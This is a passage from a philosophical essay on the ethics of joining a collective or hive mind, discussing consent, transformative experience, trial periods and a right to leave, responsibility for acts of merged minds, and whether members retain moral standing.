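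- People already behave rather like bees, building cultures that no individual fully understands.
- Some people, including Parfit, Galen Strawson and many Buddhists, don't seem tied to individualism.
- Korsgaard and Christie both admit that their arguments depend on present technology.
- A collective could itself be an individual, only larger, and the values people attach to individuals could transfer to it.

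The third reply succeeds, since Korsgaard says only that the human body is the basic agent "as things stand". The second confuses separateness over time with separateness from other people. Strawson says he has little sense of being the same self over time, but he hasn't said that he can't tell his own pain from someone else's. The fourth reply undermines their case for impartiality, because if individualism makes people selfish, a larger individual could be selfish too.

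The second objection is that people have tried something like this before, under communism, and millions suffered. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted equality and the end of capitalism, not a group mind. They also suggest that such attempts may have failed because people were separate individuals, which technology could change.

Both points are fair, but a danger remains. Rulers found it easier to sacrifice people when they believed that the whole mattered more than its members, and that belief is part of the definition of a hive mind. Technology would make that belief less dangerous only after the members had become one mind. Until then, enthusiasts could treat half-merged people as parts of something greater while those people could still suffer individually.

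The third objection, about consent, has two versions. One is that asking for consent makes no sense if individuals don't matter. Danaher and Petersen reply that most people still live in an individualist world and, if they leave it, should do so by its rules. That is correct, and the visitors should follow those rules too, whatever they think of individuals.

The other version of the objection is that nobody can validly agree to join, just as nobody can validly agree to slavery. In reply, Danaher and Petersen compare a complete merger to euthanasia and argue that members who keep enough individuality should be free to withdraw. They add that people should try moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible.

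### Agreeing to be replaced

A person can agree to something that ends her existence. When a dying woman refuses a ventilator, her doctors don't wrong her by respecting her choice. Her choice counts because it concerns her own life, and she doesn't have to be alive afterwards to confirm it. The same is true of a woman who understands that she will dissolve into a hive mind and wants that to happen.

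The comparison with euthanasia overlooks the person who may exist after the merger. A dead patient has no successor, but the hive mind would go on using the woman's memories and body. If she survives in a changed form, or if somebody new wakes up in her place, that person must live with the decision. The earlier woman's consent shows that the visitors didn't wrong her, but it doesn't entitle them to keep the later person in the collective against her will.

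She also has to understand what she is agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices this isn't possible in the ordinary sense. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all say they love it and would never go back, but they can't explain it to a human. Joining a collective mind would presumably be transformative in both ways.

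The usual method for making a risky choice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul sees two difficulties with using it here. Before she joins, the woman doesn't know what value to give to life in the collective. And if joining changes her values, there may be two answers. Suppose that, compared with her present life, she would now rate life in the collective at −50, but after joining she would rate it at +80. She could know both numbers and still not know which one to use.

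Paul suggests that such a person can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. This is a reasonable way to think about having a child. It works less well for joining a hive mind, because the woman can discover these things only if she still exists after joining.

The woman also knows more than the vampire example suggests. People can know they would rather keep a leg without having lost one. She can find out whether past members have ever left, how the collective treats people who refuse, and whether anybody would still visit her father. If the answers are bad, she can decline without knowing what membership feels like. If they are all good, she still faces Paul's problem of having to choose without that knowledge.

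The offer could be unfair even if nobody forces her. The visitors understand her far better than she understands them, and they may know exactly which words would persuade her. If most of her friends had already joined, she would lose more each week by refusing, much as competition could push people into getting implants.

### A trial period and a right to leave

Trying the link first would help with Paul's problem, provided the trial can come out either way. Suppose the woman thinks life in the collective is equally likely to be 100 points better or 100 points worse for her than her present life. Joining without a trial has an expected value of zero. Suppose instead that a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time and she joins only if it goes well. She then has a 40% chance of rightly joining and a 10% chance of wrongly joining, so the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 30 points.

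But suppose the link makes everyone who tries it want to stay, whether or not the life suits them. Then she always joins after the trial and learns nothing from it about whether the life suits her, so the expected value is zero again.

One safeguard would be to end the trial automatically and make her live unlinked for a month before deciding. She would join for longer only if she had wanted to while linked and still wanted to after that month. This would detect a link that affected her wishes only while it was running, but not one that changed her permanently, so she should also ask friends who had stayed out whether she still seemed like herself. The rule would keep out some people who would have been happy as members, but they could try again later, whereas someone who joined by mistake might not be able to undo it.

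A right to leave needs similar care, because a member who shares most of her thoughts with the collective may never want to leave. It would be safer if her membership lapsed every year unless she renewed it while disconnected. Someone outside the collective would need to be able to disconnect her.

Nobody can try out a complete hive mind or keep a right to leave it, because its members can't be recovered as separate beings. Anyone who came back from a trial wouldn't have been in a complete hive mind. Experimenting with moderate forms is sensible, but people would learn only what those forms are like. A woman who has enjoyed ten years in a loose collective knows a lot about sharing her thoughts with others, but because she still knows nothing about ceasing to be separate from them, joining a complete hive mind would be as much of a leap for her as it would have been on the first day.

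### Who is responsible

A collective also has to answer for what it does. Lyreskog and colleagues sort the relevant technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how many ways information flows between the participants:

| Kind | Acts directly on the brain? | Who is connected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | No | Users of a shared platform | A group chat |
| UniMind | Yes | A few people, with little two-way traffic | Most present links between brains |
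| NetMind | No | Many people, in all directions | Software that pools judgements to diagnose pneumonia |
| MacroMind | Yes | Many people and a computer, in all directions | None yet |

UniMinds and MacroMinds can be weak or strong. In a weak one, separate people work together, while a strong one produces a new joint being. The visitors are offering membership in a strong MacroMind.

Standard theories of joint action fit these cases badly. On Michael Bratman's account, two people act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys with linked brains moved a marker to a target for a treat. Each monkey controlled only two of the three directions of movement, so none could do it alone, and none knew that the others existed. This looks like a collective action, but none of the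 monkeys intended to act together. People in a NetMind might similarly produce a decision that none of them recognizes as theirs.

Suppose two bankers link their brains so closely that they become one mind, which steals a client's savings, and then disconnect. Lyreskog and colleagues list several possibilities: the bankers are responsible as a pair, each is responsible separately, or nobody is responsible any more because the thief no longer exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, the traditional view is that we can hold someone responsible for an act only if she is the person who did it. If the merged mind was a new individual, this view implies that neither banker is responsible, and that people could escape responsibility for a crime by merging to commit it and then separating.

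Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest two ways to avoid this. One is to ask whether the merger is reversible. If the members can separate, we can hold them responsible as individuals in a group. If they can't, we have to treat the collective as one large individual. The other is to ask what the members intended or could foresee. The bankers are responsible if they merged to steal, or could have foreseen that the merged mind would steal. Someone who could not have foreseen the theft is not responsible, and neither is someone who joined after the decision.

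Foresight is a better test of responsibility than reversibility. We already blame a drunk driver who could barely think when he hit someone, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Reversibility gives odd results when technology changes. If, ten years after a theft, an engineer invented a way to separate the members, people who hadn't been responsible for the theft would become responsible. Reversibility is more useful for deciding what to do about the theft, since no court can jail one member of an inseparable collective without jailing the rest. The court could instead make the whole collective repay the money.

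An AI that organizes the members' thoughts would make responsibility harder to trace because, as Lyreskog and colleagues point out, nobody may be able to tell how it weighed a thousand people's contributions. They also think the AI might itself become an agent with the members' support, as a patient becomes able to make a difficult decision with help from her doctors. Members could then foresee only that they were handing some decisions to a system they didn't understand, but that may be enough to make them partly responsible for the results.

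### Whether members still count

Danaher and Petersen think moral standing shifts from the members to the collective as they merge. About halfway, both count equally. Once they have fully merged, the members may have no standing left, and their consent no longer matters.

In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on early joint work with Roelofs, the philosopher Sebo suggests that standing needn't shift at all. He distinguishes networked minds, which pass mental states directly to one another, from combined minds, which overlap or are built out of each other. He argues that if a part and a whole can both have minds, both can have interests, rights and duties at the same time. Borrowing from Daniel Dennett, he compares the self to a centre of gravity. An acrobat in a human pyramid has a centre of gravity, and so does the pyramid. We use whichever one answers our question,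 and neither replaces the other.

Sebo's view would change what a collective owes its members. He gives the example of a man whose "day self" wants to stay sober and whose "night self" will want to drink. Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that the two selves can be continuous in body, mind and life story and still owe each other justice, whereas many philosophers would treat them as one person, who may do whatever he likes to control himself. In the talk, Sebo says the two selves should look for a compromise, and that one may restrain the other only as a last resort.

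This is a demanding way to think about having a drink, and most people will feel that the man is entitled to lock the cabinet. It is more convincing when applied to a collective whose members began as separate people and still disagree. If one member wants to leave, the others shouldn't treat her wish as a craving to suppress. They have to take her objections seriously as long as she has beliefs and aims of her own, however closely they are linked.

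It is also unclear how much the members' welfare counts when they share a feeling. Suppose 1,000 members feel a single toothache, and there is enough painkiller either for them or for two outsiders with a toothache each. The members have the stronger claim by 1,000 to two if we count sufferers, but the outsiders have it by two to one if we count pains. Sebo tentatively prefers to count a shared feeling once and then add any further feelings it produces in each mind. On this view, the members should get the painkiller if the toothache also made each of them separately miserable, because there would be 1,000 miseries. If they had merged so completely that there was only one misery, the outsiders should get it. Joining a hive mind could therefore mean giving up a separate claim to other people's help as well as a separate life.
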